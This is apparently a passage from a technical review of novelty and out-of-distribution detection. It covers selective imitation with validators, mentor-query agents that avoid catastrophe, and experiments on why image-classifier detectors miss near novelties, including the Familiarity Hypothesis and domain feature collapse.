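Applying Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this. It picks one policy that fits the training recordings and a small group of others that also fit them, called validators. The system follows the first policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops.

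A small group of validators is enough. Suppose we draw ten validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the chosen policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 11. The minimax theorem of game theory turns this into a guarantee against every challenger in the pool, including the expert's own policy, which the learner cannot identify. If at least one validator nearly always disagrees before the expert would, the system nearly always stops before it departs from what the expert would do.

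For policies without randomness, the rate of stopping in the training environment and the extra cost in the test environment both shrink roughly as √(log |Π| / *n*), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *n* is the number of recordings from each environment. The length of the task matters only through the highest possible total cost and the number of candidate policies. For example, with a million candidate policies, a million recordings from each environment, 95% confidence and natural logarithms, the theorem limits stopping in the training environment to 1.6% of runs and the extra cost before stopping to 6.8% of the highest possible total.

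If the expert's actions are partly random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up small differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. This takes more data. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, and with their method it can grow as fast as 1/ε⁵. If even the best candidate policy departs from the expert in a share Δ of runs, the limits include a term of the order of √Δ, which is about 10% when Δ is 1%.

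The basic guarantee leaves out any losses after the system stops, so it does not penalise stopping in a tunnel. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the system stops, and they count losses over the whole run. This version is much closer to what an operator would want, because it penalises a system that hands over too late for the expert to recover, but it requires an expert who is ready to take over.

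They tested the idea in LunarLander, a simple simulated landing game. The training environment had no wind, while the test environment had a side wind and a stronger random push at the start. In each of 20 trials, the learner had 30 recordings from each environment and used three validators. As the researchers raised the threshold for stopping, handovers soon fell to almost none without wind but fell much more slowly with it. At a suitable threshold, the system handed over reliably in the wind and hardly ever without it. But they replaced the construction in their proof with a simpler search for validators to keep the computation manageable, so the test supports the general approach more than the theorem.

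Goel and colleagues illustrate their goal with a car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and pulls over in a blizzard. But their guarantee applies only if the learner has recordings of an expert driving through blizzards. The recordings omit only how the expert used the wheel and pedals, so the guarantee still depends on someone who understood the conditions having already driven in them.

### Asking a mentor

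Other work uses no recordings from the new environment and instead lets the system ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives inputs one at a time. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes these probabilities.

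The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so the goal is demanding. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows, along with the share of steps at which the agent asks for help.

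They make an assumption they call local generalization. Copying an action the mentor took in a different situation reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, compared with the mentor's own choice in the current one. For example, if *L* is 0.01 per centimetre and the situations are 2 cm apart, copying lowers that chance by at most 2 percentage points.

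Their first result is that, even with this assumption, any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *L* equal to 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.0025% on average, but together they reduce it to about 1 in 77,000.

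The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have finite VC dimension and the inputs not to be too concentrated in any one region. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagreed with the answer. It uses the weights to propose an action for each new input. Before taking that action, the agent looks through the earlier inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one for which the mentor chose the same action. If the distance to that input is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor again, and otherwise it takes the proposed action.

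So "familiar" means close to an earlier question whose answer was the action the agent now intends to take. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance limits how bad each mistake can be. Together they bring both the gap and the share of questions to zero in the long run.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also achieve something, in environments where some actions cannot be undone. For example, an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it learns only by trying actions, it has no safe way to choose between them. When their agent can ask a mentor for help, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks less and less often. Both papers' guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance,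 so an agent with a careless mentor will be about as careless.

### The cost of distance

As with Garov and Chaudhuri's balls, the number of questions needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose each situation is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the agent treats a situation as familiar if it is within 0.1, in every coordinate, of one it has already asked about. On each axis, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the whole range. Covering the cube therefore takes 5 points in one dimension, 25 in two, and 5^*d* in *d* dimensions, which is 9,765,625 for *d* = 10. A mentor who answered one question per second would need 25 seconds for two dimensions, 113 days for ten, and about three million years for twenty.

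The same growth appears in the theorem. In the 2025 paper, the limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is now the number of dimensions. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions and about 4.2 million times as many in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of questions and errors barely fall when there are many dimensions. They suggest that a stock of earlier data could reduce questions considerably.

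A good representation with few dimensions would make the method practical. If only water depth and speed matter, 25 questions cover the space to this precision, and the other eight coordinates can be dropped. But someone has to know that those eight don't matter. If the two coordinates kept are brightness and speed, the agent still needs only 25 questions, but afterwards it will treat a flooded street as familiar.

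Plaut and colleagues illustrate this problem with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, spots of nearly the same size would call for different decisions, and local generalization could fail. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent does not need the encoding itself, only a way to compute the distance from a new question to the nearest earlier one, which they argue is easier to get.

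This reduces the understanding required, but by less than it seems. The distance still has to be large whenever the right action changes sharply, and someone who can guarantee that already knows a good deal about what matters. The paper also concedes that computing such distances perfectly is like having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which it calls a major open problem. The theorem shows what an agent could do with a good novelty detector, but not how to build one.

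### What the assumptions bring in

| Result | What the learner receives | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| PQ learning (Goldwasser and colleagues; Kalai and Kanade) | Labelled familiar inputs and an unlabelled batch of new ones | One rule from a known class is right for both |
| Selective imitation (Goel and colleagues) | The expert's situations and actions in the old environment, and situations only in the new one | The expert's policy is in a known class, or close to one that is |
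| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor who can answer at any step, and distances to earlier questions | The mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class, and near inputs call for like actions |

Collecting the unlabelled examples requires no understanding, since a camera can do it, but the learner must have encountered the new situation often enough before it decides where to abstain. PQ learning therefore suits a system that moves to a new city or handles its inputs in daily batches, but it is poorly suited to unforeseen dangers that can kill the first time they occur.

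The assumption of one true rule depends on the representation, because the rule has to give the right answer using only what the system records. No rule based on brightness alone can make the car drive on dry asphalt and stop at a flood with the same reading. Feature collapse therefore makes the assumption false, so the guarantee does not apply in the case that the argument against detection is about. An operator could not detect this failure from the unlabelled batch, because they can measure how often the system abstains on new inputs but need labels to measure how often it is wrong.

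Choosing the class of rules also requires some knowledge, though much less than understanding. The car's designers had to include rules about height, but they did not need to know which heights are safe or why. They could also add rules about many other properties in case one of those matters. This raises the VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. If the features are good, then, a designer can use a large amount of data in place of much of the understanding.

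The most obvious source of understanding here is the mentor, a person who already has it. These results still count against the strong claim, because the agent starts with no idea what to do anywhere and needs only a suitable distance measure to decide when to ask. The middle claim survives, because a suitable measure must reflect which differences matter. Only experiments can show whether networks learn such measures from ordinary training.

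## Experiments on what image classifiers fail to encode

Most of the evidence on this question comes from image classifiers, because researchers can easily withhold some classes during training and show them to the network afterwards. The usual detector uses the last layer of features, from which the network computes its answer.

### How standard detectors compute their scores

To score a class, a classifier multiplies each feature by its weight for that class and adds up the results to get the class's logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each value by the sum of these values over all classes.

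Two common detectors measure confidence. One uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class, and the other uses the maximum logit. A low value of either counts as a sign of novelty.

A third common detector, the Mahalanobis distance, ignores the weights and measures how far the features lie from those of the training data. The designer computes the average features μ of each class, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The squared distance from an input's features *z* to a class is then

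(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ),

and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance is just the sum of the squared differences, each measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, one for fur and one for wheels, each with a standard deviation of 1. Cats average 4 for fur and 1 for wheels, and trucks average 1 and 4. The logit for "cat" is the fur feature, and the logit for "truck" is the wheel feature.

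| Fur, wheels | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 (the average cat) | 95% | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | 95% | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8, 5 | 95% | 8 | 32 |

The detectors give very different results for the last input. By maximum logit it is more familiar than the average cat, but by distance it is far from everything in the training data. However, each of the three detectors gives a dog with a fur value of 4 and a wheel value of 1 the same score as the average cat.

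### Dogs that look like cats, and dogs that look like trucks

Li and colleagues produced nearly this situation in a real network. They trained it on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified new pictures of these three with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two main directions in which the features varied, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats.

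Another of their networks learned only cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. This failure is stranger because a dog looks nothing like a truck. Whether a novelty is near or far therefore depends on the network's features as well as on how the novelty looks to a person.

These networks are very small and have only two or three labels. The low AUROC for dogs may mean that the features did not encode the difference between cats and dogs at all, or that they encoded it in a form the distance measure did not detect.

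### Missing features and irrelevant ones

To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The novel pictures came from three sources: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other ImageNet classes), Textures (close-ups of patterns and surfaces), and iNaturalist (nature photographs).

For each network and each novel source, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell familiar features from novel ones, then tested it on pictures not used in training. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on examples of the novelties, which a real detector would not have. They attribute any shortfall from an AUROC of 1 to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible error.

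To help the Mahalanobis distance, they also found the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel features together, kept the best-performing number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) and discarded the rest. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. The features already contained the useful information, but the ordinary distance had mixed it with many irrelevant differences.

Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the assisted distance 0.87 and the oracle 0.90. The total error is then 0.25, of which indistinguishable features account for 0.10, irrelevant features for 0.12, and other causes for 0.03. In the experiments on the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

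Directions selected for one kind of novelty did not carry over to another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding Textures and iNaturalist pictures.

The weak claim describes the problem of indistinguishable features, and the middle claim describes that of irrelevant features. The assisted distance did better only because the researchers had already seen the novelties.

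### What confidence measures

Another problem with confidence-based detectors is that the network's confidence reflects how clearly one of its known labels outscores the others, not whether any of them is right.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network can have low confidence even though the pictures are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network can also label a novel picture with high confidence. On pictures of striped surfaces, the confidence-based detectors they tried did about as well as guessing.

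They then tested 14 networks on all three sources of novel pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, maximum softmax accepted 66.5% of the novel ones on average. Maximum logit and two related scores also accepted more than 60%.

Results varied widely between the networks behind those averages. With maximum logit as the novelty score, a small network called ResNet-18 accepted 84.6% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. The largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of unlabeled images, accepted 44.8%. That is a big improvement, but missing nearly half of the new objects still makes it a poor safeguard.

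### Attempted repairs

An obvious fix is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when its examples resemble the novelties that turn up later, which nobody can count on when driving on an open road.

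A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all labels when given examples from a collection of outliers. When tested, it improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which differ a great deal from natural photographs. It also reduced the network's classification accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as blur or fog.

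Adding familiar data to the training set does not solve the problem either. Some detectors estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though just as many novelties remain possible. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

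They also found that a better density model can be worse at detecting novelty. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to a network's features, then gradually made the fit worse. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step. This agrees with Le Lan and Dinh's proof that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection.

Finally, they compared twelve networks of different sizes. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%, so its AUROC was below 0.95. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size.

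Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes before the task begins, although they do not expect this to be enough. They also want future methods to directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that such an estimate needs some assumption about what the other sources are like.

### Is the remaining error irreducible?

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for what the oracle measured. The oracle was a linear classifier on the last layer, so it could miss information in earlier layers or information that the last layer encodes non-linearly.

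Suppose a feature is −1 for every cat, +1 for every truck and 0 for every dog, with equal numbers of cats and trucks. A linear score can only rank inputs in increasing or decreasing order of the feature. Either way, dogs rank above half of the familiar inputs and below the other half, so the AUROC is 0.5. A score based on distance from zero would separate the dogs perfectly.

Li and colleagues compared the oracle with six standard detectors, some of them non-linear, and none matched it on ImageNet-OOD. But those detectors had not trained on novel examples. A fair test would train a non-linear classifier on the same examples as the oracle.

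#### Distinctions the labels did not ask for

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that a network's last layer can keep distinctions that the training labels ignore. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, so that, for example, airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another. They then trained a network on the merged labels until it made no training errors.

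By then, the features of all pictures with the same label had moved very close together, an effect called neural collapse. Yang and colleagues found two smaller clusters inside each tight one, even though neural collapse seems to imply that the network no longer distinguished an airplane from a dog. A clustering algorithm separated the smaller clusters without using the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the resulting groups then identified the ten original classes in new pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as the same type of network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

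So features that look collapsed may still differ in ways a detector could use. However, this network had seen all ten classes during training, whereas the network in the dog experiment had never seen a dog. Yang and colleagues' merged classes also mostly looked nothing alike, so their network probably had to recognise both dogs and airplanes to give them the same label. Their result counts against the idea that training erases everything the labels ignore, but it does not show that a network develops features for things absent from its training data.

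#### Looking in earlier layers

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues had already looked in earlier layers in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019). They argued that the last layers are specialised for telling the known classes apart, not for marking the boundary around all of them. They trained a detector on the output of an early layer, using only familiar data, and it did better than the leading methods of the time. But they needed some novel pictures to choose the layer. For one network, four different sources of novel pictures all led to the same layer, but a network trained on other data had a different best layer.

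Guglielmo and Masana (2025) checked this more directly in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and computed the energy score at every layer. This score is related to maximum logit but combines all the values in a layer. They compared the usual score on the network's output with the score at the best hidden layer, which they chose using the novel test pictures. They also tried three ways of combining all layers without using those pictures.

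| Where the score comes from | AUROC, near novelty | AUROC, far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| The best hidden layer, chosen with the novel pictures | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers combined by a nearest-neighbour method | 0.851 | 0.890 |

Choosing the best layer with the novel pictures as a guide removed about 55% of the error for far novelty but only about 21% for near novelty, so the hidden layers did contain useful information. Without those pictures to guide the choice, the gain disappeared. The nearest-neighbour method did best of the three combinations on average, but it was still worse than the ordinary output score. Guglielmo and Masana did not run a linear oracle on the last layer, so their comparison does not show how much of the information was missing there.

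Later results suggest that the best layer depends on the type of novelty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that adding intermediate layers improved detection on every dataset tested. Earlier layers were best for textures and for familiar objects in corrupted images, while the last layer was best for NINCO, a set of photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Intermediate layers can also help classify images that differ from the training data, rather than flag them. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that classifiers on intermediate layers were generally more accurate than ones on the last layer across six datasets.

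In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven types of network and found that the last layer was usually the best one to use alone. Combining layers clearly helped CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. In one version, it reduced the average share of novel pictures accepted as familiar from 45.6% to 29.0%. Combining layers made almost no difference for vision transformers trained on labels. But the researchers read the intermediate layers through the network's own final output stage, which was built for the last layer, so they may have missed information that a separate classifier could use.

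In a sense, information about the dog was never lost, since the pixels contain everything the camera recorded. But in pixels and early layers, the difference between a dog and a cat is mixed with lighting, pose and background. Moving the detector to an earlier layer therefore recovers missing features but also adds more irrelevant ones, so it doesn't solve the problem. It can help when the novelty is a strange texture or a damaged image, but it helps much less when the novelty is a new kind of object that resembles a known one.

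### Detecting the absence of the familiar

Confidence-based detectors can work even if the last layer lacks features for new objects. Dietterich and Guyer's explanation, the Familiarity Hypothesis, is that these detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features.

Their first piece of evidence comes from a network they trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each picture, they counted how many features exceeded a fixed activity level. Pictures of those six classes averaged about ten such features, compared with about six for pictures of the other four classes.

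They then checked whether the missing features described the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. In pictures of known objects, they blurred only the object. A feature that weakened after blurring had been responding to the object.

One experiment examined why the highest logit for each of 857 pictures of novel objects was lower than normal for a picture of that class. The features that normally respond to the known object accounted for virtually all the variation in novelty scores. In the picture with the strongest novelty signal, the weakness of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3. A sofa counts as novel here because it lacks the features of a dog, a boat or a train.

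#### What the hypothesis predicts

If this is right, obscuring a familiar object should make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC for separating the two fell from 0.671 to 0.540, as predicted. A car with such a detector might treat an ordinary cyclist half hidden behind a van as novel and stop.

The hypothesis also predicts that maximum logit will beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the distance counts features unrelated to the class in question. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for maximum logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance.

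Their third prediction was that training on additional classes would help. They picked ten known classes and ten novel ones from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. The novelty score used only the logits of the ten known classes in both cases. Training on the additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

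This result is important to the argument against detection because the second network received no examples of the novel classes, yet detected them much better because it had learned more about other things. But CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, so almost every novel class had closely related classes among the extra 80. The experiment shows that knowing related classes helps a network detect a novel one, but not how much unrelated knowledge would help.

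Dietterich and Guyer also argued for a fourth, more worrying consequence, but did not test it. If a picture contains both a familiar object and a novel one, the familiar object activates all its usual features, so the highest logit stays high and the detector accepts the picture. It would therefore miss an unknown object lying next to a parked car. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, but that requires an object finder that can pick out things it has never seen.

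They suspect that learning from data without the novel classes inherently leads to familiarity detection, and they compare this to the poor vision of kittens raised among stripes of only one orientation.

#### Later work on familiarity

Later experiments partly confirm the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits were worse at detecting characters from other alphabets than at detecting noise, which shares fewer features with digits.

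In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) traced part of the effect to the weights rather than the features. To recognise a class, a network gives small weights to features that matter only for other classes. A novel object may activate those features in unusual ways in the last layer, but the small weights keep this from affecting the logit.

Their detector compares the features with the class average before and after the weights are applied, and multiplies the result by a rescaled version of the highest logit. They illustrate it with one ImageNet class, comparing familiar pictures with the novel pictures that the network most confidently put in the same class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, but the new detector's average scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. Across five types of network, the detector did significantly better than earlier ones.

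This narrows the Familiarity Hypothesis. The hypothesis describes logit-based detectors well, but the features themselves sometimes contain information that something unfamiliar is present. Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute the claim, which Dietterich and Guyer relied on, that novel objects produce weaker features overall. Some studies have found this and others have found the opposite, so feature strength alone is not a reliable signal of novelty.

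### Novelty that resembles the known

If detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, they should perform worst on new things that have nearly all of those features. The clearest measurements come from Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, then tested whether maximum logit could detect species absent from the training data. They trained each network from scratch so that it could not have learned about the novel species elsewhere.

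They measured the distance between two species by counting the steps up the tree of life to the nearest group that contains both. A new species from the same genus as a known one is one step away. New bird species are at most four steps from the known birds, and plants and fungi are seven steps away.

At one step, the AUROC was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. It rose steeply with distance, except that plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals six steps away. This may be because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which made them familiar to the network even though it had no label for them.

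Lang and colleagues call the difficulty at short distances the familiarity trap, and give the example of a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible one. This is a problem for safety because the novelties a system is most likely to mistake for something harmless are also the ones a detector is most likely to miss. However, the bird network correctly named only 67% of new photographs of species it knew, so some of the failure at one step reflects the general difficulty of telling similar birds apart.

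Networks trained to name species detected novelty better than those trained to name only broader groups, even when the novelty belonged to a different broad group. This fits the result with the 80 extra classes, since in both cases the network had to learn finer distinctions than the detection task seemed to need.

Lang and colleagues also tried training the network to avoid features shared by whole groups of species. For birds, this raised the AUROC at a distance of one step from 0.680 to 0.699 but made distant novelties harder to detect. The best score also depended on the distance. Maximum logit was best at most distances, but disagreement between several networks was better for plants and fungi.

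Near novelty is still harder to detect with newer and larger networks. In Li and colleagues' tests with maximum logit, ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, classified 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD pictures as familiar but only 54.4% of textures. The gap was smaller for the largest DINOv2 network, with figures of 44.8% and 34.4%.

### Which version of the argument the experiments support

The experiments support the weak claim, as expected. When a network has learned no feature that separates dogs from cats, the standard detectors fail on dogs. This happens even after ordinary training, with no attacker or contrived input, so step 3 of the argument describes a real effect.

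The evidence for the middle claim is more informative because the results could have been different. The last layer often contained the difference between familiar and novel pictures, but detectors missed it because they had no way to identify which features mattered. The same was true of hidden layers. In both cases, the researchers improved detection substantially by using the novel pictures to choose the features, and most of that improvement was impossible without them.

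These experiments give little support to the strong claim that detecting novelty requires understanding. The network with 80 extra classes did not need information about what the novel objects were, what they do or how to respond to them. It did need many finer distinctions between objects, though that is much less than understanding. Nobody obtained good detection of near novelty from a narrow classifier just by choosing a cleverer score.

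Almost all of these networks learned only to assign labels from a fixed list, and the most dramatic failures come from networks with only two or three labels. Such failures are weak evidence about networks trained for a broader purpose. DINOv2, which learned without labels, is the exception. It missed far fewer novelties than the small classifiers, but even with the oracle's help it did not separate them all.

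## Experiments with general-purpose and untrained features

The first reply to the argument relies on general features, which a network learns from a huge and varied collection of pictures before the task begins. DINOv2 learns such features, but they still missed many novelties in Li and colleagues' tests. Later experiments show which novelties can be detected with such features.

### Why a narrow task can erase the setting

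*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a single domain, meaning pictures that share a sensor, style or subject, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Recording that a picture is a microscope slide doesn't help a network tell one type of tissue from another, because every training picture is a slide. The network may therefore be unable to detect that a handwritten digit is not a slide.

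Their theorem uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They divide each input *x* into class features, which determine its label *y*, and domain features, which identify its domain. The theorem assumes that the two are independent and that training finds a representation *z* that minimises

*I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*).

The first term penalises storing any information about the input, the second rewards storing information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. Yang and colleagues prove that if *z* keeps everything needed for the label and minimises this quantity, then *z* contains no information about the domain features.

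For example, four equally common types of tissue take 2 bits to distinguish. A representation that stores only the type has a loss of 2 − 2β. If it also stores one independent bit about the colour of the stain, the loss is 3 − 2β. The extra bit raises the loss by 1 whatever the value of β, so the best representation leaves it out.

In practice, ordinary classifiers don't directly minimise this quantity, and a large network can keep information it does not need. Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur, and they extend the argument with Fano's inequality, a standard result that sets a minimum error rate for guessing from too little information. The assumption of independence also fails for varied collections such as ImageNet, where keeping information about the background helps classification because an underwater scene is a good clue that the animal is a fish.

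### Eleven narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite photographs, clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset, trained on the rest, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. The withheld classes served as novelties from the same domain. Novelties from other domains came from eight collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

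*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reverses the definition of FPR@95 used so far. The threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector then flags by mistake, so "false-alarm rate" is a better name for it. The 2025 results appear to use the same definition.

The table gives average false-alarm rates for ten of the datasets, excluding rocks. The task network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which the researchers then trained on each dataset.

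| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features left as they were | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Maximum softmax, task network | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, task network | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, task network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours in the task network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The first row is the most important result. General features almost perfectly separate satellite photographs from images of house numbers, even without training on satellite photographs. But they are poor at separating satellite photographs of forests from those of rivers when only one of the two was in the training set. A hospital that used them to catch 95% of unfamiliar tissue types could expect to send most of its ordinary slides to a person as well.

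The researchers also trained DINOv2 itself on each task, which made its features better at telling classes apart but much worse at recognising a different kind of picture. With nearest neighbours again, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 25.4% for other domains and fell from 79.7% to 61.9% for unseen classes. Comparing DINOv2 before and after this training gives better evidence for the theory than comparing it with ResNet-50, because the type of network and its starting point stay the same.

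#### The two-stage filter

The last row of the table uses both sets of features:

1. Compute DINOv2's features for all the training pictures, without changing DINOv2.
2. For a new picture, measure the distance in those features to its 50th-nearest training picture.
3. Flag the picture if that distance is greater than the corresponding distance for 99% of the training pictures.
4. Otherwise, pass the picture to an ordinary detector that uses the task network's features.

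The filter cut the false-alarm rate for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% but did not change the rate for unseen classes. It is useful to a hospital whose files sometimes get mixed up, because a chest X-ray sent to the colon classifier by mistake will nearly always stand out. It does not help detect an unseen disease that looks like those in the classifier's training data.

Rocks were the exception, with a false-alarm rate for other domains that was still 52.5% with the filter. The rock collection includes a kitchen with a marble countertop, and outliers like that raised the distance threshold so much that all sorts of pictures were accepted. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 98% of the training pictures reduced the rate to 27.9%. The filter can't determine whether a kitchen belongs in a collection of rocks, so someone has to decide.

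#### How complete is the collapse?

The results support a weaker effect than the theorem describes. For the kidney-tissue network, the false-alarm rate for other domains was 76.6% with maximum softmax but only 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. Both scores came from the same trained network, so it must have kept a good deal of information about the domain, which its confidence did not reflect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the information directly. The information may be present even when a detector fails, though a detector's success does prove that it is there.

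The paper's best-known figure also needs a correction. The opening gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits shown to a medical network, but in the detailed results that is the colon network's average over all eight outside collections. The result for digits alone is 38.2%, which is still very poor, given that a small child could tell the two kinds of picture apart.

Training without labels does not avoid the problem either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that if the features a network learns without labels are independent of the features that determine the labels, detection is certain to fail, however one chooses the familiar data. The paper calls this label blindness, and it is nearly the mirror image of domain feature collapse. The paper also warns that a convenient choice of novel test data can hide the problem, which is a reason for caution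 about good results on standard benchmarks.

### Teaching the task network about the wider world

The two-stage filter has to run DINOv2 alongside the task network. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues tried to build some of DINOv2's knowledge into the task network instead.

They first measured how much information the task network had lost. ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, but those numbers may vary in only a few directions. The effective rank counts these directions, giving less weight to those with little variation. It is 5 for five directions with equal variance, and about 1.4 for two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance. For six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes. The colon network, which was trained on six types of tissue, had an effective rank of 5.2.

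The paper explains this with a simple linear model, which is less idealised than the earlier theorem. Engineers usually penalise large weights during training. A feature unrelated to the label doesn't reduce the classification error, so the penalty pushes its weight to zero. After training, changing that feature in an input, by any amount, doesn't change the representation.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 as a teacher:

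1. Compute DINOv2's features for each training picture.
2. Remove the directions that separate the average features of the classes. The remainder mostly describes style, texture and other variation within a class.
3. Train the task network to predict the label and, through a second output, the direction of this remainder.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the second output once training is finished.

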